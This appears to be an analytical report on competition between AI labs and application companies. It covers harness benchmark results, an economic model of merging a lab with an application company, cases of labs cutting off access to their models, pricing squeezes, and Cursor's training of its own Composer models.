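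The biggest lead for a lab's harness in coding comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 timed tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, a neutral harness, under the standard time limits. Most of that gap closed when the time limits were up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

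So Codex mostly made the model faster. Arjmandi found the same pattern with Opus 4.8, which hit his 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs in the independent harness but only once in Anthropic's. Speed matters to a programmer waiting for an answer. The independent harness also cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task with GPT-5.5. With Opus it appeared to cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much, but missing billing records could reverse that result.

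Earlier Terminal-Bench scores show how easily a technical fault can look like a harness effect. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, quote scores for Opus 4.5 of 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. But Buchanan and colleagues report that the Chinese lab Z.ai raised Opus 4.5's score by about as much, from 52.4% to 57.9%, just by repairing the test environments so that Claude Code could run properly in them.

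The model also matters more than the harness in larger collections of results. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 62,682 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and attributed 88% of the variation in agents' ability to the model, 8% to the harness and 4% to the particular pairing. A special fit between Claude and Claude Code would show up mainly in that 4%. The model's share would probably be smaller among the few leading models, because a leaderboard also includes much weaker ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three independent harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes and the model 2.7%, while most of the rest came from the tasks and from chance.

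### Where the harness matters more

The labs' harnesses do better on office work. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested harnesses on 44 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and similar services, running each task five times. Without added instructions, the labs' harnesses beat OpenClaw, an independent harness, by 2 to 29 points. Adding guides to each service and a set of general working rules cut the lead to between 1 and 6 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from instructions that an outside company could write. OpenClaw's default security settings, which allow only six shell commands, may also have held it back.

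An independent harness did better on questions about applying rules, which are closer to a lawyer's work. In *DAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 reached 60% on numerical problems in tax law with the Terminus-KIRA harness, well above its score in Codex. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve other agents' harnesses, found that a model working in its own lab's harness won 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent.

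The effects of developing a product and a model together are easier to see when the product is used with a different model. *kw-bench* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code with another company's model. Claude Code gives the model PDF pages as images, which suits Claude's vision, but in this test it sent those images again on every later call. Its tools returned 6.78 million characters to the model, compared with 277,000 for a small independent harness. The model couldn't call Codex's editing and search tools at all, because they were designed for the format OpenAI's models use.

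Training can create the same dependence in a model. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost as much as 29 points when run in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. A lab that sells API access has a reason to avoid this because its customers use many harnesses. The small gaps for Opus and GPT-5.5 suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly avoided it in coding.

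Harness engineering can still improve results. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a very small context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same settings also helped three other models without retuning. An application company could make this improvement and keep it after switching model suppliers.

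These experiments can't show whether owning a product leads to better models. If Anthropic trains on Claude Code sessions and Claude improves, API customers also get the improvement once Anthropic sells them that model. A harness comparison uses the same model on both sides, so it can't detect a gain in the model itself. The experiments do suggest that Cursor can buy most of the benefit of Anthropic's product data without owning the data, as long as Anthropic sells it the same model.

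### When should one company own both?

An application company also learns by using a model. After a year of building on Claude, its engineers know which instructions work and where Claude makes mistakes, and some of that knowledge would not carry over if they moved to Gemini. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; version of November 2026) analyses how this learning affects the case for combining a lab and an application company.

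In the first of two periods, a lab sets a fee *w* for each unit of use and an openness *η*, meaning how much it publishes to help others adapt its model. An application company then chooses *Q*, its effort in adapting the model. Better adaptation attracts more use, and the units make use equal to *Q*. Each unit earns the company *θ*, and *c* sets the cost of adaptation, so its profit is:

(*θ* − *w*)*Q* − *cQ*²/(1 + *η*)

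The company earns the most when *Q* = (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*)/2*c*, so it does more adaptation when the fee is lower or the lab is more open.

In the second period, a rival lab arrives with a low fee. If the application company stays with the first lab, its experience divides the cost of adaptation by 1 + *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is its first-period use and *k* is how much it learns about this particular model from each unit of use. If it switches, it loses that saving, but whatever the first lab published also helps it adapt the rival's model and divides the cost by 1 + *η*₁. When the two labs offer equal terms, the company stays if *kQ*₁ is at least *η*₁.

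The first lab plans for this. If learning is weak, it earns the most by charging a high fee, publishing everything and letting the customer leave. If learning is stronger, it tries to keep the customer by publishing less. If learning is stronger still, it cuts its fee so that the customer uses the model more and becomes more attached to it.

If the lab and the application company merge, the application business no longer pays a fee, so it does more adaptation and gains more experience. The merged company publishes everything, because its own application can't switch to a rival's model. But in the basic version of the economic model, the merged company must use its own AI model in both periods, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

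One of the paper's examples uses *θ* = 5, *c* = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives the results below. Joint profit is what the first lab and the application company earn together. Consumer surplus is the value users get from the product. Welfare is the sum of joint profit, consumer surplus and the rival lab's profit.

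| Arrangement | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, *k* below 0.192 | 43.4 | 103.8 | 154.2 |
| Merged, no learning (*k* = 0) | 31.3 | 39.1 | 70.3 |
| Merged, *k* = 0.15 | 45.9 | 92.8 | 138.7 |
| Merged, *k* = 0.18 | 48.8 | 107.7 | 156.6 |

When the companies are separate, the result is the same for every *k* below 0.192, because the application company switches to the rival's model and its experience with the old one no longer helps. Without learning, the merger doubles first-period adaptation from about 3.1 to 6.3. But the merged company's adaptation stays at 6.3 in the second period, while a separate application company would reach 14.1 on the rival's model. At *k* = 0.18, experience raises the merged company's second-period adaptation to 13.3, and the first-period gain outweighs the remaining shortfall.

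When *k* is above 0.192, the application company would stay with the first lab even without a merger. The merger then removes the fee without giving up a rival model that the company would have used, so profit, consumer surplus and welfare all rise.

In this example, merging is profitable for the two companies when *k* is above about 0.124, but it raises welfare only when *k* is above about 0.176. At *k* = 0.15, the companies gain from merging, but their users and society as a whole lose. A lab's eagerness to own applications is therefore poor evidence that users will benefit.

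Two of the example's assumptions make the merger look worse than it might be in practice. The first is that the merged company must always use its own model. It would do less harm if it could use the rival's model for some of its work. The second is about how much a closed lab's published documentation helps a rival's customers. It probably helps them less than the example assumes, so staying with the lab's own model would sacrifice less.

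This paper's "data flywheel" is also narrower than the loop that labs describe. It covers only the application company's know-how and holds the underlying model's quality fixed. If owning the application also improved the lab's models, integration would have a benefit that the calculation leaves out.

Xu and colleagues don't estimate *k* for any real product. They suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then measuring how much cheaper new tasks become on that model and on a rival's. The harness comparisons provide rough evidence for coding. General-purpose harnesses work about equally well with many models, so much of the knowledge built into them seems to carry over, which weakens the case for integration. Less might carry over from a contract-review tool with years of instructions and checks tuned to Claude.

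### Does usage data give labs a lasting lead?

Search engines are the usual example of a lasting lead built on data. Each click helps the engine rank results, better results attract more users, and smaller rivals never catch up. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contested Ground* that generative AI has so far lacked a loop this strong, because a conversation is much harder than a click to turn into an automatic improvement.

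Those who doubt that chat data alone can secure a lead find their best evidence in what happened to OpenAI's. ChatGPT gained a hundred million users in two months, which gave OpenAI far more conversations to learn from than anyone else had. Yet by the autumn of 2024, many other models had matched or passed GPT-4 on MMLU, then a widely used test of general knowledge.

*Contested Ground* comes from Charles River Associates, a consultancy. Three of its four authors work there and have advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI. A finding that the market is competitive suits such clients. The fourth author, Chiara Farronato of Harvard, joined an Anthropic advisory council after the research. But anyone can check the benchmark scores, so the authors' interests give more reason to doubt their forecasts than the scores.

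The paper's age is a bigger limitation. It appeared in June 2025, four months after Claude Code's release, and coding sessions contain clear successes and failures that most chats lack. The paper also predicts that feedback loops could revive as applications draw on more private data. Even so, Claude Code's popularity did not prevent the spell of weaker models in 2026 that Mowshowitz described. Product data may show a lab early what to fix, but other labs have coding products too, and any lab can pay experts to write similar tasks.

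In its own field, an application company can have better data than a lab. Cursor can see which edits programmers keep from several labs' models, and it has begun training its own models. A legal startup can see which suggested clauses lawyers accept, if its clients allow it to use that information. It may also employ lawyers who know why a clause that suits a buyer in England would be useless in Texas, knowledge that usage logs don't contain.

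A lab can put what it learns into the model, across every field at once. A startup that buys its model has to put its knowledge into instructions, tools and tests instead. This limits how far the startup can improve the model's reasoning, but the startup keeps that knowledge when a new model arrives.

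## How a lab can disadvantage customers it competes with

A legal startup whose product runs on Anthropic's models depends on access to them, however much it knows about contracts. Anthropic now sells a legal tool too, so it could win customers by making the startup's tool worse. Economists call this foreclosure, which means using control of something rivals need to weaken them or push them out of their market.

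The crudest method is to end a rival's access to the lab's models. A lab could also answer the rival's requests slowly, keep a useful feature for its own product, or set prices that leave the rival no profit. To outsiders, most of these actions look like ordinary business decisions.

| Method | What an outsider could observe | Innocent explanation that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access | Requests fail, or a model vanishes from a product's menu | The customer broke its contract, or the lab is short of chips |
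| Slower or less reliable service | The API has longer waits, more errors or tighter limits than the lab's own product | Demand is high, or the customer pays for a cheaper tier |
| Withheld features | Something works in the lab's product but not through the API | The lab is testing an unfinished feature on its own users first |
| Undercutting on price | A subscription includes more use than the same money buys through the API | Most subscribers use far less than their limit |
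| Restrictive contract terms | The published terms forbid some kinds of competition | The lab wants to stop customers copying its model |
| Using customers' plans or data | The lab launches a similar product soon after seeing a customer's plans | Both companies responded to the same obvious demand |

The startup's engineers can measure their own errors and waiting times, but they can't see whether Anthropic's legal team gets better service.

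### Four cut-offs

The best-documented dispute began in June 2025, when Anthropic ended nearly all its direct supply of three Claude models to Windsurf, whose AI code editor competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. Days earlier, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and had been willing to keep paying, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), a notice to Windsurf's users. Other providers could supply only some of the Claude capacity Windsurf needed, so it removed the models from its free plan and discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Programmers who bought access directly from Anthropic could still use Claude in Windsurf.

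Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news that OpenAI was taking over the company for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the reported takeover was the main reason, because "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025).

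OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's founders, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. A Windsurf vice-president said usage had not dropped significantly during the outage, although restoring Claude was users' most common request, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025). An executive has reason to play down such a drop. At least one customer, the startup founder Ronald Mannak, had moved to Cursor because Claude 4 was easier to use there, The American Bazaar reports.

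Windsurf competed with Claude Code before, during and after the cut-off, and the main change was its expected owner. That fits Kaplan's explanation better than a plan to remove Claude Code's competitors. Both motives may have played a part, since Brookings points out that Anthropic was building up Claude Code for the same customers at the time.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself two months later. On 1 August 2025 it announced that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch, as Crouse reports in *Claude API Controversy* (2025). OpenAI replied that it was comparing Claude with its own models, which it called standard industry practice. It also called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to The American Bazaar. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal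 tools to compare the models on coding, writing and safety, and such comparisons can show engineers what to fix in their own model. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

In January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that Cursor had said this was a new policy Anthropic was applying to all its major competitors, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Wu expected the loss to make xAI less productive but also to push it to develop its own coding product, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*.

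Brookings says xAI had been using Cursor to help train and test its model. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely thinks Anthropic probably wanted to prevent distillation, in which one lab trains its model on the answers of another lab's model. The hostility did not last. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February, and by May Anthropic was renting an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from SpaceX.

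SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the purchase on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites a lack of confidence that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms and notes that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated them. OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and it gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days. During that period, Cursor would keep OpenAI's existing models but would not receive new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

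OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw its models from Cursor. The market researcher IDC (2026) argues that removing them from a leading alternative harness strengthens OpenAI's own Codex. The damage to Cursor might have been small, since its chief executive said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor, The State of AI (2026) reports.

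OpenAI extended the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the deal includes Astra and adds stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs. This outcome gives OpenAI's stated reason some support, because the company settled for safeguards on its outputs and kept supplying a direct competitor to Codex.

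### Who loses access, and what it costs them

All four disputes involved another lab, either as the customer or as the customer's owner or expected owner. Cursor competed with Claude Code throughout and kept its access to Claude. The known cases therefore give little reason to fear that Anthropic will cut off a startup simply for competing with one of its products. Anthropic's support for Cursor in August 2026 is weaker evidence of restraint, because by then Anthropic depended on Cursor's new owner for computing power.

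Critics interpret the Windsurf case more harshly. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe it as a dominant supplier using "a kill switch against a downstream competitor". They are right that Anthropic had this power and used it at very short notice. But they don't mention that Anthropic restored access six weeks later, when Windsurf was still a competitor.

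The immediate harm seems to have been modest in each case, though most of the evidence comes from executives with an interest in downplaying it. Founders who hope to sell their companies face a less visible harm. OpenAI will offer less for a coding tool if it expects the tool to lose access to Claude on the day of the sale. Founders could therefore get lower prices even if Anthropic never cut off another customer.

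Four public disputes in about fifteen months is a small number, given that Anthropic alone had more than 300,000 business customers by October 2025 (Besanson, *The Inference Bottleneck*, 2026). However, the public count leans towards famous companies, because a two-person company that loses its account is unlikely to draw a public statement from an Anthropic executive. Gergely reports that Anthropic has also banned corporate accounts without warning.

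### Competing products and competing models

A lab doesn't need to end anyone's access to discourage competition if its contract already forbids it. The three largest American labs' published terms differ in what they forbid. Brookings quoted these clauses in March 2026:

| Lab | What the customer may not use | Forbidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its services | Building a competing product or service, which includes training competing models, or reselling the services, unless Anthropic approves |
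| Google | Its services | Developing models that compete with services such as the Gemini API |
| OpenAI | Its models' output | Developing models that compete with OpenAI |

All three clauses protect against distillation. Without such a clause, a rival could buy millions of answers from Claude and use them to train a similar model for far less than Anthropic spent. Google and OpenAI forbid this without mentioning competing products, so Anthropic's mention of them gives it a power it does not need to protect its model.

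The difference in wording matters most to a startup that only writes instructions and tools around a lab's model. But some application companies, including Cursor, now also train models. If Cursor trained a coding model on edits suggested by Claude, Gemini and GPT, it could violate the terms of all three suppliers.

Large customers also negotiate terms that are not published, as Cursor did with OpenAI. An outsider reading OpenAI's website could not have known that OpenAI could cancel Cursor's contract if Cursor changed owners.

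### Slower answers and missing features

A lab could quietly hurt a rival that relies on its models by making the service slightly worse instead of cutting off access. If Harvey's legal tool took nine seconds to answer and Anthropic's took six, some lawyers would leave, and Harvey might blame its own software.

Besanson proposes a way to check whether a lab serves its own product better than its API customers. A tester sends the same request through the product and the API at the same time, and repeats this for months in different regions, at different price tiers and under light and heavy use. Differences caused by short-lived congestion should then average out, leaving any lasting difference.

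Even this test would be hard to interpret. A lab's own product adds instructions, searches and saved results to the request, so the model no longer receives the same text. In Arjmandi's harness experiment, Opus 4.8 ran out of time far more often in an independent harness than in Anthropic's. From the timeouts alone, an outsider couldn't tell whether a competitor was getting slower service or the independent harness was making more calls per task.

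As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than outside coding tools. But nobody had systematically measured differences in service, so the lack of evidence does little to show whether they exist.

Complaints that a model has become worse are common but rarely conclusive. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers reported that Opus 4.6 had deteriorated, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing capacity to its next models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage, or a change in the work people were giving the model, could have looked the same. Gergely describes similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, which a shortage would explain better than an attempt to hurt competitors.

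In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with deliberately weakened performance on tasks related to building AI software or hardware, and at first did not tell customers when they were affected. After a public backlash, it agreed to notify them, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Anthropic said it wanted to stop rival labs and foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their own technology. Developers worried that the limits would spread to ordinary features of AI applications. The episode shows that a lab can lower quality for particular types of task without announcing it, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic was protecting its own applications.

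Missing features are easier to notice, because a developer can compare the API's documentation with what the lab's product does. Why a feature is missing is usually less clear. A lab may try a new memory feature in its own product first because it can remove it there overnight, whereas removing it from the API would break other companies' software. If the feature is still missing from the API a year later, that explanation becomes hard to believe. Labs also withhold some of their strongest models entirely from outside developers, often for safety reasons.

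### When worse service pays

A lab that gives a rival worse service may win some of the rival's users, but the rival may also stop buying from the lab. Besanson, of Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, built an economic model of this trade-off.

One lab sells access to several application companies and runs a competing application. It picks one level of service quality for its own application and another for its rivals, each between 0 and 1. Quality here covers speed, reliability and features, and higher levels cost the lab more. At the lab's most profitable choice, the gap between its own service and its rivals' is:

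gap = (1/*γ*) {*α* · *m* · *sU* [(1 − *sU*) + *s*] − *pρη*/*q*}

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* | How steeply the cost of better service rises | 1 |
| *α* | Share of an application's quality that comes from the lab's service | 0.6 |
| *m* | Lab's margin on its own application: price minus running cost | 1.43 |
| *sU* | Market share of the lab's application | 0.3 |
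| *s* | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| *p* | Fee each rival pays for access | 0.1, then 0.5 |
| *ρ* | Probability that a rival enters the market as the lab's customer | 0.5 |
| *η* | Percentage rise in that probability when service improves by 1% | 0.2 |
| *q* | Service quality the lab gives its rivals | Calculated below |

The first part of the formula is what the lab gains by attracting users, either by improving its own application (the term 1 − *sU*) or by making a rival's worse (the term *s*). The second part is the access revenue the lab loses because worse service discourages rivals from buying. Dividing by *γ* makes the gap smaller when service quality is expensive.

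The example holds market shares and the probability of entry fixed. The lab improves its own service until further improvement would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.18.

Giving a rival better service earns the lab more fees but loses it some of its own users. The lab stops improving the rival's service when its quality, *q*, satisfies *q* = *pρη*/*q* − 0.026, where 0.026 is the value of the users the lab would lose (0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.1). With a fee of 0.1, *pρη* is 0.01 and *q* is about 0.09, half the quality of the lab's own service.

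With a fee of 0.5, the solution is about 0.21. The lab now earns so much from each rival that it would serve its rivals slightly better than itself, so it no longer has an incentive to discriminate against them. The two levels are equal at a fee of about 0.37.

Much of the gap at the lower fee exists because good service earns the lab more in its own application than through a small access fee. The rest comes from competing with its customers. If the lab had no application, the 0.026 would drop out and it would give them a quality of 0.10. Competing with them lowers this only to 0.09. An auditor who treated the whole gap as sabotage would greatly overstate the harm to rivals.

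In the formula, the price war between labs strengthens a lab's reason to discriminate, because lower API prices reduce what it loses by driving a rival away. But the same competition also gives rivals other labs to switch to. In the example, raising *η* from 0.2 to 1 has the same effect on rivals' service as raising the fee from 0.1 to 0.5. Whether discrimination is profitable in practice therefore depends heavily on how easily application companies can switch labs.

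Besanson's equations include only one lab, so they capture rivals' ability to switch labs only indirectly, through *η*. They also assume particular formulas for demand and cost, and treat all rivals as identical. In the equations, each rival pays the fee once, however many users it has, whereas real API bills grow with use. Charging by the token weakens a lab's incentive to take users from its customers, because the lab loses the API income from those users. If Anthropic earns $20 on the tokens Harvey uses for each lawyer and would earn $50 by serving that lawyer directly, taking the lawyer from Harvey is worth only $30.

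Besanson also applied the formula to real companies and reported service gaps of about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. He treats these numbers as a rough ranking of risk and says they are not estimates. Even the ranking may be unreliable, because his inputs for Google can't produce 0.27. With *α* at 0.8, *m* at 0.4, *γ* at 1 and twenty rivals, the formula gives at most about 0.08, even if Google had no access revenue to lose.

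### A subscription cheaper than its own ingredients

A lab can also disadvantage a rival through pricing, without lowering the quality of its service. Suppose a programmer's monthly Claude use would cost $1,000 at API prices. Anthropic's $200 Max subscription covered about that much use or more, according to the small blog VibecodedThis. A company that bought Claude through the API and matched the $200 price would lose $800 a month on this programmer. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, because the supplier leaves too little room between its wholesale and retail prices for a rival to survive.

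An ordinary flat-rate plan can look the same. Suppose ten subscribers each pay $200, and nine use $100 worth of Claude while the tenth uses $1,000 worth. The lab collects $2,000 for use that would cost $1,900 through the API, so a rival paying API prices could afford to offer the same plan if it had the same mix of customers. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing the average use per subscriber, which the lab knows but outsiders generally don't.

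In late 2025, programmers got around the price difference by copying the login credentials from a Claude subscription into an outside harness such as OpenClaw, which then ran at the subscription price. Anthropic blocked this on 9 January 2026 and explicitly banned it in its February terms, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. The block evidently left gaps, because in early April Anthropic announced that subscribers who used OpenClaw would have to pay separately. Thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher, The Next Web (2026) reports.

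Corsummit's *Anthropic cuts off OpenClaw third-party subscriptions* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic executive, as saying that demand had grown quickly and that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". An agent can keep running overnight, after a person would have stopped typing. Anthropic gave affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI in February, called the cutoff a betrayal of open-source developers.

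In May, Anthropic partly reversed itself, announcing that subscriptions would again cover outside harnesses, but under a separate allowance. According to the code-editor company Zed, subscribers to the largest Max plan would get $200 a month to spend in these tools from 15 June, and would pay standard API rates once they had used it up. The subscription would include some use of other harnesses, but far less than before.

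Anthropic really was short of computing capacity. Gergely reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it doubled some of Claude Code's usage limits and substantially raised API limits for its Opus models, so outside developers also got some of the new capacity.

But a shortage of computing explains a limit on how much people use better than a limit on which harness they use, since someone who runs Claude Code all night also uses a lot of computing. Anthropic may be able to serve Claude Code at lower cost, because it can design the harness to reuse earlier calculations, and that would justify some difference in price. Without published costs, nobody outside the company can tell how large a difference would be justified. Most likely, Anthropic had to ration its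 computing and chose a method that also favoured its own product.

Faced with the same choice, Google restricted subscribers who used Gemini through OpenClaw in February, while OpenAI agreed to let people use Codex subscriptions in outside harnesses, including OpenCode. OpenAI also used the dispute to attract Anthropic's heaviest users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Its openness was therefore partly a way to win customers, and it might not last if Codex became the market leader.

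### What customers reveal to their supplier

Anthropic can learn something about the business of Lovable, an app builder, without reading its prompts. If Lovable's monthly bill doubles, Anthropic knows that people want to make apps this way. It also knows roughly how much computing the work takes, and so what a competing product would cost to run. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar labs from using customers' data to copy their products, but they name no lab that has done so. Such copying would be hard to prove, because Anthropic could also have learned of Lovable's popularity from the news.

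A lab can learn much more about a customer from a partnership than from the customer's bills. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, an AI design tool. Weeks earlier, it had asked the design-software companies Figma and Canva to act as partners, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. Shortly before the release, Anthropic reportedly added enough features to make the product compete directly with both. Figma withdrew from the partnership, and Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, left Figma's board.

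Dylan Field, Figma's chief executive, said publicly that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". The Decoder's account includes no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic may not have planned the expansion when it approached its partners, since product plans often change late and an AI company can add features in days that once took months. But a late change would not explain why Figma felt misled.

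Krieger's two roles created an obvious conflict. He was a director of Figma while in charge of products at Anthropic, which was about to compete with it. Directors normally see a company's plans well before the public does. Krieger may have kept everything he learned to himself, but Figma had no way to check. Field's complaint was about honesty, and he did not accuse Anthropic of copying Figma's plans. Neither his anger nor the loss of Figma as a partner shows that Claude Design took customers from Figma or Canva.

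## How application companies respond

A company whose supplier also competes with it can buy models from several labs, run an open-weight model, train its own model, or specialise in work that a lab would struggle to take over. Cursor bought models from several labs, then trained its own on top of an open-weight one, and later sold itself to SpaceX, which owns a lab.

### Buying from several labs

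Using several model suppliers at once, or multi-homing, lets a company move work between them. Redirecting requests to another lab can take one line of code, but adapting the instructions takes more work. Instructions that work well with Claude may work poorly with GPT, so the company has to write and test a version for each model, and test again whenever a lab replaces one. The company may also lose a volume discount by splitting its purchases.

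Cursor had a good reason to switch models in the summer of 2025. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reports that it was running up huge bills with Anthropic. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, Cursor and JetBrains, an older maker of programming tools, changed their default model from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, according to the research firm Sacra. Sacra put GPT-5's average cost at 40–45% of Sonnet 4's. A company that spent $10 million a month on Sonnet 4 and moved half the work to a model costing 45% as much would cut its monthly bill to $7.25 million.

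Many users never change a default, so whoever sets it can direct a lot of traffic. Palazzolo's *The Power of Defaults* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all courted application developers for this reason. But being the default doesn't guarantee lasting traffic. A year after Cursor switched its default to GPT-5, OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic at Cursor, according to its chief executive.

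Multi-homing works best when one lab raises its price or ends access and the others don't, and it helps much less when they all behave alike. Palazzolo reports that Cursor and similar companies were struggling because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their prices steady, whereas Bertrand's model predicts a price war. There are also few alternative suppliers. Brookings cites an estimate by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise model market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. All three sell coding tools. Some users also want one particular model, as Windsurf learned when it lost Claude.

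### Running an open-weight model

A lab cannot withdraw an open-weight model that an application company has already downloaded. The company can run it on rented chips or pay a hosting service by the token. Because several hosts can sell the same model, competition between them should keep the price close to the cost of computing.

Startups seem to use Chinese open-source models more than large companies do. Brookings reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm a16z, told an interviewer there was an "80% chance" that a startup seeking the firm's money was using one. It also reports that in-house developers at large companies make little use of them. Casado's figure is his impression of the companies that approach one firm, so it doesn't measure market share.

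The best open-weight models are still some months behind the labs' best. That may not matter for sorting invoices, but a programmer choosing between two editors will notice. Some customers, such as government departments, may refuse a Chinese model wherever it runs. The company also takes on security and safety checks that a lab would otherwise handle. It can keep its copy of the model forever, but it can't make the developer publish the next version. If Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, stopped releasing them openly, every product built on Kimi would slowly fall behind.

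### Cursor trains its own model

Cursor went further and trained an open-weight model for its own product. The research site Amplifying says the main reason was Cursor's dependence on Anthropic, and adds that Cursor reportedly once supplied 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. That share is hard to believe, because Sacra puts Cursor's own annualised revenue at $500 million in May 2025, when Anthropic's was about $3 billion. Even if Cursor had paid Anthropic all its revenue, it would have supplied only about a sixth of Anthropic's.

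Anthropic depended less on Cursor than that figure implies, but Cursor still needed Claude. Amplifying reports that the success of Claude Code prompted an internal push at Cursor in January 2026 to build more of its own models. Cursor had already released its first Composer model in October 2025, and Willison noted that the company then avoided questions about whether it was built on someone else's model.

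By the second version, Cursor was open about this. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that Cursor started with Kimi K2.5 and trained it in two phases. The first, continued pretraining, deepened the model's knowledge of programming by training it to predict more text, most of it code. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempted whole tasks in a close imitation of the Cursor editor. Gains in the first phase carried over to the second.

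Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, explained why the company trained its own model in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A model's weights have limited capacity, and a model that uses all of it for software engineering in Cursor can be better at that work and cheaper to run. Starting from an open model also let Cursor get something useful to users quickly. A model this specialized may do worse in other products, but Cursor didn't need to sell it for those uses.

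Cursor still had to run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at the same time to teach the first Composer to use the editor's tools. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the company added harder tasks and more complex environments, and worked on how the model communicates and how much effort it puts into a request, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding-agent index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and second on both cost and time per task. Labs have released stronger models since then. The table compares Composer 2.5's price with other models' prices from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and the technology site tbreak. The example job uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, without discounts for repeated text.

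| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $1.60 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $8.00 |

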